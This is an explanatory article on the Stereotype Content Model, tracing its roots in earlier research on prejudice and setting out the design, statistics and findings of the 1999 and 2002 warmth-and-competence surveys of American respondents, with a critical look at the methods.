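# The Stereotype Content Model: warmth and competence as measures of social stereotypes, from the 2002 survey to language models

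## What the model claims and where it came from

The Stereotype Content Model (SCM) is a theory in social psychology that stereotypes of social groups differ chiefly on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how well-intentioned people think a group is, and covers friendliness and trustworthiness. Competence is how able they think the group is to carry out its intentions. Many groups score high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, Americans commonly describe older people as kind but not very capable, and rich people as capable but cold. The theory also explains these judgements: people see a group as competent when it has high status, and as lacking warmth when they think of it as a competitor.

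*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) gave the theory its standard form and reported surveys of nine American samples that largely supported it. A 2007 extension, the BIAS map, links each kind of stereotype to emotions and to kinds of help or harm, while a rival theory, the ABC model, uses different dimensions. Researchers have since applied warmth and competence to language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text, usually by repeatedly predicting the next word, and can then produce text of their own. Much of the text they learn from describes people, so they also pick up common ways of describing social groups.

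### Beliefs, feelings and what "society" thinks

In this field, a stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like, prejudice is a feeling towards the group, and discrimination is behaviour towards it. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008) distinguish the three in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*. The Stereotype Content Model depends on this distinction because somebody can hold a flattering belief about a group and still feel hostile towards it. Psychologists call a person's own group the in-group and every other group an out-group.

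A cultural stereotype is what people think their society believes about a group. A person can know that Americans regard some group as cold without agreeing. The SCM surveys measure cultural stereotypes by asking respondents how "society" views each group and telling them that the researchers are not interested in their personal beliefs. One reason for this approach is that people dislike admitting to prejudice. The other is theoretical and goes back to Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly, who ran the best-known early study of stereotypes in 1933. The students they surveyed agreed with one another about ethnic groups far more than their own acquaintance with those groups could explain. Katz and Braly concluded that such prejudice was "largely a matter of public attitude toward a race name or symbol".

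Their follow-up, *Racial prejudice and racial stereotypes*, compared public and private answers. Sixty Princeton students ranked ten ethnic groups by how much they would like to associate with them. Asking for private preferences instead of public attitudes made a significant difference for only one group, Black people, whom the students placed one rank higher in private. So public and private answers can be similar, at least among these students in the 1930s, who were ranking groups by preferred company and not by traits. But a survey of cultural stereotypes still doesn't measure how many people privately hold them.

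### Prejudice as plain dislike

In proposing the SCM, Susan Fiske and her colleagues argued against a view that they traced to Gordon Allport. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), Allport defined prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". On this view, a prejudiced person thinks badly of an out-group in every respect and reserves praise for the in-group. If the person did say something kind about an out-group, psychologists tended to attribute it to guilt, which the person felt because they also held egalitarian ideals.

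Fiske and her colleagues were challenging Allport's account of prejudice, but Allport himself had noticed that prejudice was less simple, and his examples gave them one of their first clues that the account was wrong. *(Dis)respecting versus (Dis)liking* (Fiske, Xu and colleagues, 1999) opens with his remark that people admired Abraham Lincoln for being thrifty, hardworking and ambitious, and disliked Jews for the same qualities. It also retells his account of a children's reading test. The children read that Aladdin lived in Peking, was idle, and liked playing better than working, and then had to choose what kind of boy he was. Most of the class answered that he was Black, although "Chinese" was among the choices. Bruno Bettelheim and Morris Janowitz had drawn the same contrast in Freudian terms in 1950, with Black Americans stereotyped as driven by impulse and Jews as driven by pride and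 ambition.

### The older work on traits

Katz and Braly had asked one hundred students to pick traits for ethnic groups from a checklist, and other researchers repeated the exercise at Princeton about every twenty years. Over time the stereotypes mostly became more favourable and the students agreed less about them. The repeat studies never produced a principle that explained the lists. By the 1990s most social psychologists had stopped studying the content of stereotypes, which seemed to change with the times, and studied the process of stereotyping instead. Fiske and colleagues wanted to show that content follows rules too.

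The model's two dimensions come from research on how people judge individuals. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, gave students a list of an imaginary person's traits and asked what the person was like. The list included "intelligent", "skilful", "industrious" and "determined". For some students it also included "warm" and for others "cold", and this one word changed the whole impression. An intelligent person comes across as wise if warm and sly if cold. Mark Zanna and David Hamilton later argued that the word had this effect because nearly everything else on the list concerned ability, so it was the students' only information about the person's sociability.

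In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues studied how people judge personality without choosing the dimensions beforehand. They asked undergraduates to sort 64 traits into sets likely to occur in the same person. They then used a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to turn the sorting into a map, on which traits lie close together if people often put them in the same set. Two directions stood out. One ran from socially bad traits to socially good ones, such as sincere and good-natured. The other ran from intellectually bad traits to intellectually good ones, such as persistent and skilful. The directions were almost at right angles, so knowing a trait's place on one helps little in predicting its place on the other.

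Other researchers had arrived at similar pairs of dimensions under other names. Robert Bales, who observed small groups at work, separated the task side of their behavior from the social side. Guido Peeters distinguished traits that benefit the person who has them, like ambition, from traits that benefit other people, like tolerance. Karen Phalet and Edwin Poppe came closest to the SCM when they mapped Central and Eastern European stereotypes of nations and ethnic groups in 1997. Of 58 stereotypes, 37 were mixed, either competent but immoral or moral but incompetent.

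The idea that one prejudice can take both a hostile and a benevolent form came from Glick and Fiske's earlier work on sexism. Their Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a questionnaire published in 1996, measures two attitudes. Hostile sexism is resentment of women who compete with men or challenge their power. Benevolent sexism is the belief that women deserve men's protection and have special virtues suited to different roles from men's. Fiske and colleagues reported in 1999 that hostile sexism predicts negative attitudes towards career women and feminists, while benevolent sexism predicts positive attitudes towards homemakers. The two scores correlated moderately among women and male college students, but not among adult men. In the SCM, Fiske and colleagues proposed that the pattern found in attitudes towards women also holds for groups across society.

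### From intent and ability to status and competition

Fiske and colleagues argue that these two dimensions follow from what people need to know about each other. Somebody who meets a stranger first wants to know whether the stranger means well or ill, which is a judgement of warmth. They then need to know how effectively the stranger can act on those intentions, which is a judgement of competence, because good or ill will matters little in somebody who has no means of acting on it. Fiske and colleagues suggest that people judge groups in the same way.

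In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) recast the argument in evolutionary terms, as the problem of telling friend from foe, and added that people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight. They cite a finding that people who see a face for a tenth of a second judge its trustworthiness more reliably than its competence. The priority of warmth is less well established than the two dimensions themselves. In 2002 the team had suggested that competence might matter first, because intentions count only in people who can act on them. Asch's experiment does not settle the question either, though psychologists often cite it as evidence that warmth comes first. In *Forming impressions of personality*, a 2014 replication and review, Nauts, Langner and colleagues object that this reading does not fit Asch's own theory, in which the weight of any trait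 depends on the traits around it.

According to the SCM, people judge a whole group's warmth and competence by its position in society, which has two aspects, status and competition. Status is the group's perceived prestige and economic success. Competition is the extent to which people see the group's gains as other people's losses.

Status should lead to perceived competence because people tend to explain someone's position by their character, and like to think that the world gives people what they deserve. Believing that high-status people are competent also makes the existing ranking look fair. The prediction isn't trivial, because people could just as well decide, out of resentment, that those at the top are stupid and inherited their money or cheated.

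Competition should lower perceived warmth because a group whose goals clash with one's own looks ill-intentioned. In the SCM, competition includes taking a share of limited resources. Welfare recipients therefore count as competitors to people who see them as taking from a fixed sum of public money, even though they do not compete with anybody for prestige.

Earlier theories had also derived stereotypes from social position. Donald Campbell traced ethnic stereotypes to the kinds of work each group did, and Alice Eagly traced gender stereotypes to the roles of homemaker and breadwinner. The SCM replaces particular roles with two general variables, so it can cover the old, the rich and the disabled with one set of rules. Phalet and Poppe's data had already given it some support. Their respondents saw powerful nations as competent, and saw nations they thought were in conflict with their own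 as less moral.

### The four combinations

Status and competition can each be high or low, which gives four combinations, each with its own stereotype and expected emotion. The examples come from the 2002 paper.

| Stereotype | Position in society | Expected emotions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High warmth, high competence | High status, not competitive | Admiration, pride | The in-group, close allies |
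| High warmth, low competence | Low status, not competitive | Pity, sympathy | Older people, disabled people, housewives |
| Low warmth, high competence | High status, competitive | Envy, jealousy | Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists |
| Low warmth, low competence | Low status, competitive | Contempt, disgust, anger, resentment | Welfare recipients, poor people |

A mixed stereotype is high on one dimension and low on the other. In the model, prejudice against warm but incompetent groups is paternalistic, and prejudice against competent but cold groups is envious. Only the bottom row of the table matches the older picture of prejudice as all-round contempt. The top row is ambiguous because it may hold the respondent's own group or the groups that a society treats as its standard, such as the middle class in the United States. For many American respondents, these are the same.

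The emotions follow from how people assign blame for an outcome and how they compare themselves with others, two ideas taken from research on individuals. People pity a group that is badly off through no fault of its own and threatens nobody. They feel anger and contempt if they think the group could have helped itself and is living at their expense. They admire a successful group when its success takes nothing from them, and envy it when they lack the same advantage and feel deprived by its success.

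### The hypotheses

The model makes five claims, and any of them could fail while the others stood.

1. Warmth and competence differentiate the stereotypes of different groups. If prejudice were plain antipathy, a single scale from liked to disliked would do the job as well.
2. Many stereotypes are mixed. The authors attach no number to "many", which makes this claim hard to refute outright.
3. Perceived status predicts perceived competence. A culture of sour grapes would show a weak link or a reversed one.
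4. Perceived competition predicts low perceived warmth.
5. Each of the four combinations draws a distinct emotion: admiration, pity, envy or contempt.

"Predicts" has its statistical meaning here. A survey can show that groups seen as high in status are also seen as competent, but Fiske and colleagues acknowledge that a reputation for competence might influence status, rather than the reverse.

### How a flattering trait can serve prejudice

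The authors argue that when a stereotype mixes a compliment with an insult, the compliment usually reinforces the insult rather than softening it. They call this functional because the two together justify the way people treat the group.

The stereotype of older people is roughly "nice but dotty". Their supposed incompetence is used to justify keeping them out of charge, while praising their warmth marks them as harmless and rewards them for staying so. Telling an older colleague not to work too hard is friendly, but it is also a way of telling them to step aside. Cuddy, Norton and Fiske (2005) describe this as a more complex form of prejudice than the hostile kind, because it mixes negative beliefs with ones that feel positive to the person who holds them. The pattern is much older than modern egalitarian manners. Defenders of slavery and European colonialism described their subjects as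 warm, simple people in need of guidance, so guilt about equality can hardly explain every kind word about an out-group. Believing that a group is warm also doesn't imply feeling warmly towards it.

The flattering half of the stereotype of Jews is competence. Anti-Semitic conspiracy theories depend on it, because people fear a secret plot only if they think the group could organise one. Once someone believes that a group means harm, signs of its ability make it more frightening. The authors note that agreeing that Jews are "extraordinarily clever" is at least as likely to indicate dangerous anti-Semitism as the lack of it. They connect this kind of envy with extreme violence, and contrast the Nazi image of Jews as an enemy so powerful that it had to be destroyed with the colonial image of Africans as people whom Europeans could safely exploit.

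A person can hold a mixed stereotype without feeling torn. The 2002 paper avoids the word "ambivalent" for that reason, although the 1999 article had used it freely and the 2008 review went back to it. A bigot can admire a group's skill and also resent the group for it. This is a persuasive account of how the beliefs fit together. The further claim that mixed stereotypes are common *because* they protect the existing order is harder to establish. Ratings of groups can be consistent with it, but they do not show what purpose the stereotypes serve.

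### The 1999 studies

In one of the first tests, in 1999, Fiske and colleagues asked 42 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts, two-thirds of them women and most of them White, to rate how society views 17 groups on 27 traits, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The groups included Asians, Jews, housewives, feminists, blind people, migrant workers and Southerners. The researchers looked for traits that students rated in a similar way for most groups, and kept five for competence (competent, intelligent, confident, competitive, independent) and five for warmth (likable, sincere, good-natured, warm, tolerant). They dropped the negative traits, such as greedy and spineless, because students agreed about them for some groups but not for others.

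At this stage the theory was simpler than the later model. It predicted two kinds of out-group, each high on one dimension and low on the other. Thirteen of the 17 groups showed a significant gap between the two ratings. Six were rated more competent than warm, with rich people at the top, and seven were rated more warm than competent. A cluster analysis, which gathers nearby points into sets, also produced two.

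The sets differed much more in competence than in warmth, however. Their centres were 1.34 points apart on competence and only 0.20 on warmth, so "warm" and "cold" overstate the difference the students reported. The evidence that groups rated higher on one dimension were rated lower on the other was also weak. Across all 17 groups, the correlation between warmth and competence was −.30, too weak to be statistically significant with so few groups. It reached −.57 only after the researchers removed welfare recipients, the one group that students rated clearly low on both. Three years later, the model included a separate category for such groups.

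A second survey, of 43 other students, covered status and competition. Status correlated at .95 with competence, and competition at −.59 with likability. These correlations are based on each group's average ratings, and averaging tends to make correlations look stronger because it removes disagreements between students. The researchers had also expected cooperation to raise likability, but their questions didn't measure cooperation as intended. Students took "cooperative relations" to mean depending on a group whether they wanted to or not, and their answers had almost no correlation with likability (−.17).

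In 2002, Fiske and colleagues listed the faults in their earlier studies. They had chosen the groups themselves, so a critic could say they had picked ones that fit the theory. The survey on status and competition had measured each dimension with a single trait. All the respondents were students at one north-eastern university, who might have been too liberal or too polite to deny any minority at least one good quality. Black Americans had scored in the middle of both scales, which made little sense for such a prominent target of prejudice. The researchers suspected that students were averaging two opposite images, one of Black professionals and one of poor Black people. Finally, neither survey had asked about emotions. For the new surveys, the team asked other people to name groups, combined the trait and structure questions in one questionnaire, recruited adults as well as students in several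 states, and divided Black Americans by class.

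## How the 2002 survey was designed

The 2002 survey consists of four studies, with nine samples of Americans in total. All the respondents filled in a questionnaire about a list of social groups. The researchers changed the lists, the questions and the respondents from study to study, often because they had found a fault in the previous version.

| Study | Purpose | Respondents | Groups rated |
|---|---|---|---|
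| 1 | Measure traits, status and competition in one questionnaire | 73 students and 38 other adults, Massachusetts | 23 |
| 2 | Repeat the test with better scales and a less selective list of groups | 148 students, Massachusetts | 25 |
| 3 | Try a short version on people of other ages and regions | 125 students in Colorado, 61 adults in Massachusetts, 64 adults in Wisconsin, 25 retirees in Florida, 19 retirees in Illinois | 6 |
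| 4 | Measure emotions towards the groups from Study 2 | 55 students, Massachusetts | 24 |

The article gives a total of 230 participants for Study 3, but the samples it lists add up to 294. The difference of 64 is the size of the Wisconsin sample, so the total may leave out that sample. The article's comparisons of warmth and competence cover all five samples.

### The respondents

The students took part for course credit or as volunteers. Most of the other adults in Study 1 were friends or relatives of University of Massachusetts students, who earned extra credit for recruiting them. These adults answered at home, unsupervised, and the researchers discarded 12 of their 50 questionnaires because the respondents hadn't followed the instructions.

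Study 1 was also tiring, because students had to answer 26 questions about each of 23 groups, or 598 in all. They finished in under half an hour, at about three seconds per answer. Fiske and colleagues suspected that a minority of students had hurried and rated some groups higher than others on every question, regardless of its content. In Study 2 each student therefore rated only half the groups, and in Study 3 each person gave only 72 answers.

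These are convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach rather than drawn at random from the population. About two-thirds of respondents were students. Most were White, and in Study 4 all but five were women. Unrepresentative sampling matters less here than it would in a poll of personal attitudes, because the researchers were using respondents as informants about American culture. But informants from one place can share a wrong idea of what other Americans think. The researchers worried that people in Massachusetts might be unusually likely to believe that their culture credits success to talent and hard work.

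They designed Study 3 to check for this. Its samples came from five states and their average ages ranged from 20 to 78, although they too were mostly White. Cuddy and colleagues later published a map of stereotypes from a representative sample of American adults.

The team also compared the answers of White women, White men and members of minorities in the two samples of Study 1 and in Study 2. Only 8% of 280 comparisons showed a significant difference, which they took as evidence that people were reporting a shared stereotype rather than a personal one. However, the test could easily have missed real differences. Only 26 of the 148 students in Study 2 did not identify as White, and half the sample rated each group, so only about 13 minority students rated any one group.

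### Choosing the groups

The researchers began with a pilot study so that they would rely less on their own choice of groups than they had in 1999. They asked 24 students and seven other residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, to list between eight and sixteen types of people that "today's society categorizes into groups". Nearly three-quarters named Black people. Just under half named Hispanics, and the same number named rich people. Only one person named housewives, and nobody named feminists.

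Fourteen of the 23 groups in Study 1 matched groups on these lists. The researchers chose the other nine themselves. They kept feminists and added "sexy women" because earlier research had repeatedly found both to be common stereotypes of women. They divided Black Americans into professionals and poor people to see whether two opposite images had cancelled each other out in the earlier surveys. They included migrant workers, house cleaners and Arabs as groups that might matter outside the Northeast, and kept blind people for continuity with the 1999 studies. The article does not explain why they included Northerners.

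The claim that many stereotypes are mixed depends on which groups are surveyed, because adding or removing groups can change the proportion with mixed stereotypes. Study 2 therefore used a fixed rule to select them. Fifty-four students and other adults answered the same question about the groups that society recognises, and the survey included every group that at least 15% of them named. This produced a list of 21 groups, which no longer included housewives, feminists or blind people.

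In the new pilot study, the researchers also asked which groups American society considers very low in status. They wanted to give the older theory of prejudice as plain dislike a fair chance, and these groups seemed most likely to fit it. From the answers, they added welfare recipients, homeless people, drug dealers and people with intellectual disabilities (listed in the questionnaire as "retarded people"). Finally, students named groups they belonged to, such as Whites, Christians and the middle class. Study 1 had included few such groups, so it could hardly test the prediction that people see their own group as both warm and competent.

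The researchers removed drug dealers, one of the low-status groups, from the analysis as an outlier because respondents rated them so far below every other group on warmth. Removing an outlier is a common way to keep one extreme case from distorting the statistics, but here it also removed the clearest example of a group that people rate low on both warmth and competence.

For Study 3, the team sorted the groups from Study 1 into six sets, putting similarly rated groups together, and took one group from each set: welfare recipients, housewives, older people, feminists, Black professionals and rich people. In the Illinois retirement home, people with intellectual disabilities replaced older people because the residents were old. Within each set, the researchers preferred groups whose ratings were far from the middle of the scales and consistent among the adults in Study 1. Study 3 can show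 whether other Americans recognise the same stereotypes, but not how common mixed stereotypes are, because the selection favoured groups with clear-cut reputations.

### What the questionnaire asked

Each trait question began "As viewed by society" and asked how competent, warm and so on the members of a group are. Respondents answered on the same five-point scale as in 1999. They were told to report other people's views, not their own, so that they could be frank.

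| Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent | Competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent, skillful | Competent, confident |
| Warmth | Tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere | Friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured, sincere | Warm, sincere |
| Status | Prestigious jobs, economic success, education | Prestigious jobs, economic success | Economic success, education |
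| Competition | Special breaks, power, resources | Special breaks, resources | Special breaks, resources |

The biggest change between Studies 1 and 2 was to the measure of competence. In Study 1, groups that people saw as competitors also tended to score high on competence, which the theory does not predict. The researchers realised that they had helped create this link by counting "competitive" and "independent" as signs of competence. Somebody who thinks a group competes with others for resources will naturally call it competitive. For Study 2, they dropped both words and, with the help of a thesaurus, added "capable", "efficient" and "skillful".

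The measures of status and competence had a similar overlap, because asking how well educated a group is resembles asking how intelligent it is. The researchers left the education question out of Study 2. It reappears in Study 3 only because they had started that study before finishing Study 2. For the new warmth scale, they dropped "tolerant" and added three words. Two of these, "well-intentioned" and "trustworthy", are closer to the theory's definition of warmth as good intentions.

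The competition questions have a different problem. In a questionnaire about society's view, they asked about the respondent's own position. They asked whether special breaks for a group, such as preference in hiring, would make life harder for "people like me", and whether resources that go to the group take away from those of "people like me". Study 2 made this worse by adding in-groups. Three-quarters of its respondents were women, and they had to judge whether resources that go to women come at the expense of people like themselves. Fiske and colleagues admitted that in retrospect they might have phrased these questions differently. Later surveys ask instead about "other groups in America" and "the rest of society", according to Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt in *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception*. The emotion questions in Study 4 combined the two viewpoints in one sentence,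 asking whether, as viewed by society, a group "make[s] your group feel" envious, sympathetic and so on.

Asking people about society's views frees them to be honest, but it also changes what they report, even when the wording is consistent. In *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* (Findor, Lášticová and colleagues, 2020), 1,269 ethnic Slovaks rated either the Roma or the Hungarian minority. Some gave their own view and others the view of most people in Slovakia, and the instruction significantly affected the ratings of warmth and competence. One possible reason is that people often overestimate how prejudiced others are.

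*'Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not'* (Kotzur, Veit and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which people gave lower ratings when they answered for society than for themselves, but only on a dimension where the group's reputation was already poor. Asking about society could therefore make stereotypes look more mixed than they are in people's own minds. For example, if older people have a reputation for warmth but not for competence, asking about society lowers their competence score but not their warmth score, which widens the gap between the two. Kotzur and colleagues suggest measuring shared stereotypes by averaging personal views. Respondents would then not have to guess what other people think, but this would bring back the problem of respondents who hide their prejudices.

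Rating many groups in one sitting may also have encouraged mixed answers. Findor and colleagues point out that the 2002 article does not report randomizing the order of the groups, and that people who rate several groups at once may compare them and try to be fair. Cuddy and colleagues mention a related suggestion by Charles Judd and his co-authors that people are especially likely to balance a low score on one dimension with a high score on the other when comparing groups that it would be rude to condemn outright. Study 2 presented each half of its list in two opposite orders, which reduces the effect of a group's position but does not stop respondents from comparing groups.

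### Turning answers into scales

The researchers used factor analysis to group questions that people answered in similar ways. Suppose respondents who rate housewives highly on "warm" also tend to rate them highly on "sincere" and "good-natured", however they rate them on "competitive". The three warmth questions then seem to measure something in common, which statisticians call a factor.

The researchers analyzed the answers about each group separately, which meant 23 analyses in Study 1. Each analysis usually produced five to eight factors, counting only those that explained more of the variation in the answers than a single question would. The researchers then looked for factors that recurred across groups. They found competence, warmth, status and competition, which became the four scales. Questions about cooperation also formed a factor, but as in 1999 they did not yield a useful scale,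 so the researchers left them out. The scales used only 15 of the 26 questions in Study 1.

The survey's results are good evidence that Americans can distinguish warmth from competence when they describe a group, but weaker evidence that these are the two main dimensions of stereotypes. Factor analysis can only find dimensions among the traits the questionnaire includes, and the original list of traits came from research on gender stereotypes, which was already organised around a similar pair of ideas. The questionnaire could not have shown whether people also sort groups by religion or politics, for example.

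As in 1999, all the traits in the final scales are positive. Fiske and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that prejudice often consists of withholding praise, and that people usually describe others by giving them more or less praise. But a low score is hard to interpret, because someone who gives a group 2 out of 5 for "trustworthy" may think its members are dishonest, or only that they aren't known for being trustworthy. So a "cold" group lacks a reputation for warmth, but may or may not have a reputation for cruelty or deceit.

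The researchers next checked each scale's reliability, or how consistently its questions measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who score a group high on one question also score it high on the others, and close to 0 when their answers are unrelated. The minimum is often set at .70. In Study 1, the alphas for competence were .90 among students and .85 among the other adults, and for warmth they were .82 in both samples. The alphas for competition were lower, at .69 and .61, and the shorter version in Study 2 scored .67. An unreliable scale adds random error, which tends to make real relationships look weaker. The competition scale's low reliability may therefore be part of the reason when competition predicts warmth less well than status predicts competence.

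### From ratings to a point on the map

In the example below, three people rate librarians, a group that was not in the survey, on the five competence traits and four warmth traits from Study 1. The numbers are invented.

| Invented respondent | Competence ratings | Average | Warmth ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 3.6 | 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 | 4.2 | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 |
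| C | 3, 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3.0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| All three | | 3.6 | | 3.5 |

Librarians therefore go on the map at 3.6 for competence and 3.5 for warmth, although only respondent A sees them as about equally competent and warm. B sees them as more competent than warm, C sees them as warmer than competent, and these differences cancel out. A group may therefore be in the middle of the map because people see it as average on both traits or because they hold opposing views of it.

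After placing every group on the map, the researchers used cluster analysis to find sets of neighbouring points. They began with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each group in its own cluster. At each step, the computer merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread of points within clusters, until only one cluster is left. The early merges join groups that are close together. When a merge joins clusters that are much farther apart than in earlier merges, the researcher uses the number of clusters just before that merge.

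In Study 1, the jump came when four clusters merged into three, so the researchers settled on four. The same rule gave five clusters in Study 2, where the in-groups formed an extra one, and three in Study 3, which had only six groups. Fiske and colleagues concede that the method is poorly suited to so few groups. Because deciding what counts as a jump takes some judgement, they also checked whether the clusters reappeared in other samples and whether they differed in ratings not used to form them, such as status and emotions.

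A second method, k-means clustering, was used to assign each group to a cluster. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the computer assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one centre is at 4.0 for competence and 3.0 for warmth, and another is at 2.5 and 3.6. Librarians are 0.64 points from the first and 1.10 from the second, so they are assigned to the first cluster. Their warmth is much closer to that of the second, but the large difference in competence outweighs this. The same can happen with real groups if they differ more in competence than in warmth, as they did in this survey.

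Cluster analysis will divide almost any set of points, even one without natural gaps. Because it formed these clusters from warmth and competence scores, they can be expected to differ in those scores. The agreement between samples and the differences in other ratings are better evidence that the clusters are real.

The researchers also tested each group separately for a mixed stereotype. They took the difference between each respondent's competence and warmth scores for the group, and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. This test is less strict than the theory, because the lower of the two scores need not be low. A group with 4.0 for competence and 3.5 for warmth could pass, even though both scores are above the middle of the scale. The team therefore also counted the groups that both passed the test and belonged to a mixed cluster.

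The researchers tested the predictions about status and competition using two kinds of correlation. For the group-level correlation, they averaged all respondents' ratings of each group, then checked whether, for instance, groups with higher average status also had higher average competence. For the individual-level correlation, they calculated the same relationship within each respondent's answers, then averaged the results over all respondents. The group-level correlation is usually higher. It describes the view of the groups that respondents share, and can be strong even when few individuals' answers follow the pattern closely.

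## What the 2002 survey found

The 2002 survey supported all five of the model's claims, but some much more strongly than others. Respondents distinguished groups by both warmth and competence, though more sharply by competence. Between 38% and 57% of the groups fell into mixed clusters, depending on the sample. Perceived status predicted perceived competence almost perfectly, but perceived competition predicted low warmth less strongly. Respondents' emotions toward the groups mostly followed the predicted pattern, but the poor drew more pity than contempt.

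### Where the groups fell

Study 2 is the most complete because its list included both in-groups and groups of very low status. Its 24 groups formed five clusters, shown here with their average ratings on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Cluster in Study 2 | Groups | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent than warm | Asians, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 |
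| More warm than competent | Disabled people, older people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| Low on both | Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 |
| High on both | Christians, middle-class people, students, White people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Middle | Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanics, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.16 | 3.14 |

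The groups that scored high on both dimensions largely matched the respondents, most of whom were White women at university. Fiske and colleagues suspect that this cluster mainly consists of groups that American society treats as its standard, but they concede that the inclusion of women and students suggests some in-group favouritism.

The poorest groups come closest to the older picture of prejudice as plain dislike, but respondents rated all three as somewhat warmer than competent. Drug dealers, whom the researchers had removed as an outlier, were the only group near the bottom of the map that scored even lower on warmth (1.45) than on competence (2.31).

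The other samples produced similar clusters, except that none had a cluster high on both dimensions. In each cell below, competence comes first and warmth second.

| Cluster | Study 1, students | Study 1, other adults | Study 3, five samples combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent than warm | 4.04, 3.12 | 3.78, 2.94 | 3.93, 2.83 |
| More warm than competent | 2.49, 3.62 | 2.50, 3.48 | 2.94, 4.00 |
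| Low on both | 2.29, 2.66 | 2.41, 2.74 | 1.86, 2.42 |
| Middle | 3.14, 3.14 | 3.12, 3.01 | None |

The average ratings are more stable than the membership of the clusters. The authors counted only 16 of the 23 groups in Study 1 as clustering reliably, both across the two samples and across solutions with two, three or four clusters. The other seven were disabled people, house cleaners, Hispanics, migrant workers, Arabs, gay men and "sexy women". Disabled people are one of the model's standard examples of a group seen as warm but incompetent. The students' ratings put them in that cluster, but the other adults' ratings put them in the same cluster as poor people.

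Fiske and colleagues had expected respondents to rate "sexy women" as warm and incompetent, but both samples rated them as slightly more competent than warm. The researchers had a "brainless bimbo" in mind, and wondered afterwards whether some respondents had been thinking of a "villainous vamp".

Competence separated the groups more than warmth did. Among the students in Study 1, the highest and lowest clusters were 1.75 points apart on competence and 0.96 on warmth. In Study 2, the figures were 2.32 and 1.37. Fiske and colleagues describe the disparity as far smaller in Study 2, but these figures barely support that, since the range for warmth rose only from 55% to 59% of the range for competence. As an explanation for the disparity, the researchers suggest that competence has more visible public signs, such as academic success, while nothing comparable reveals a group's intentions.

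The two mixed clusters still differed in warmth, by an average of 1.28 standard deviations when the researchers compared group averages and 0.83 when they compared individual ratings. Both differences are large by the usual conventions in psychology. A single scale from liked to disliked would therefore have lost a lot of information, which is consistent with the model's first claim.

### How many stereotypes were mixed

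The number of groups that count as having mixed stereotypes depends heavily on the test used. The easier test requires only a significant gap between a group's warmth and competence ratings, while the stricter one also requires the group to belong to a mixed cluster.

| Sample | Groups rated | Significant difference between the two ratings | In a mixed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, students | 23 | 20 | 13 |
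| Study 1, other adults | 23 | 17 | 11 |
| Study 2 | 24 | 19 | 9 |

In the article's tables, all the groups in mixed clusters also passed the easier test. For the other adults in Study 1, the tables show 11 such groups passing, but the text gives 10.

Groups can pass the easier test without being ambivalently stereotyped. In Study 2, welfare recipients pass because respondents rated them very low on competence and merely low on warmth. White people pass too, because their competence score was about half a point above their warmth score, though both were high. Cuddy and colleagues nevertheless use this test in their 2008 review, reporting that an average of 83% of groups across the American samples scored significantly higher on one dimension. They conclude that most groups had ambivalent stereotypes, but the cluster counts support a weaker claim.

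The share of groups in mixed clusters fell from about half in Study 1 to 9 of 24 in Study 2, which had the less selective list. Part of the drop comes from adding in-groups, which were not predicted to be mixed. Without the five groups in the high-high cluster, the count is 9 of 19, or 47%. In both studies, then, roughly half of the out-groups fit the claim that stereotypes are mixed, and only three of those in Study 2 were seen as low in both warmth and competence.

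That is strong evidence against treating prejudice as plain dislike. But it leaves out the seven groups in the middle, for which the model had no category. They include Black people, Muslims, gay men, Hispanics and Native Americans, who are among the groups people most often have in mind when they talk about prejudice in the United States.

### Black professionals and poor Black people

The researchers had already met this problem in 1999, when "Black people" landed in the middle of both scales. Study 1 therefore split the label into Black professionals and poor Black people. Students rated Black professionals 0.55 points higher on competence than on warmth, and the group fell in the same cluster as Asians, Jews and rich people. They rated poor Black people 0.50 points lower on competence than on warmth, and that group fell near the bottom of the map with poor White people and welfare recipients.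 The gap for poor White people was almost identical, at 0.52. Ratings thus differed much more by class among Black Americans than by race among poor people. Study 2 used the single label again, and the group again landed in the middle.

Fiske and colleagues concluded that two opposite images had cancelled each other out in the earlier surveys. A later finding about gay men, another group in the middle, fits this explanation. *Images of Black Americans* (Fiske, Bergsieker and colleagues, 2009) reports that a dozen subgroups of gay men also spread out across the map when researchers asked about them separately.

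The explanation is plausible, but the survey does not establish it. If some respondents were thinking of professionals and others of poor people, their ratings of "Black people" should have varied more than their ratings of other groups. The researchers looked for extra variation in the middle groups and did not find it. Each respondent may instead have combined the two images into one middling rating.

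The new labels also indicated the group's status. "Professional" and "poor" nearly answer the questions about jobs and money, and the theory holds that people judge competence from status. Dividing almost any group this way might produce different ratings for its subgroups, even if people don't have two separate images in mind when they hear the group's ordinary name.

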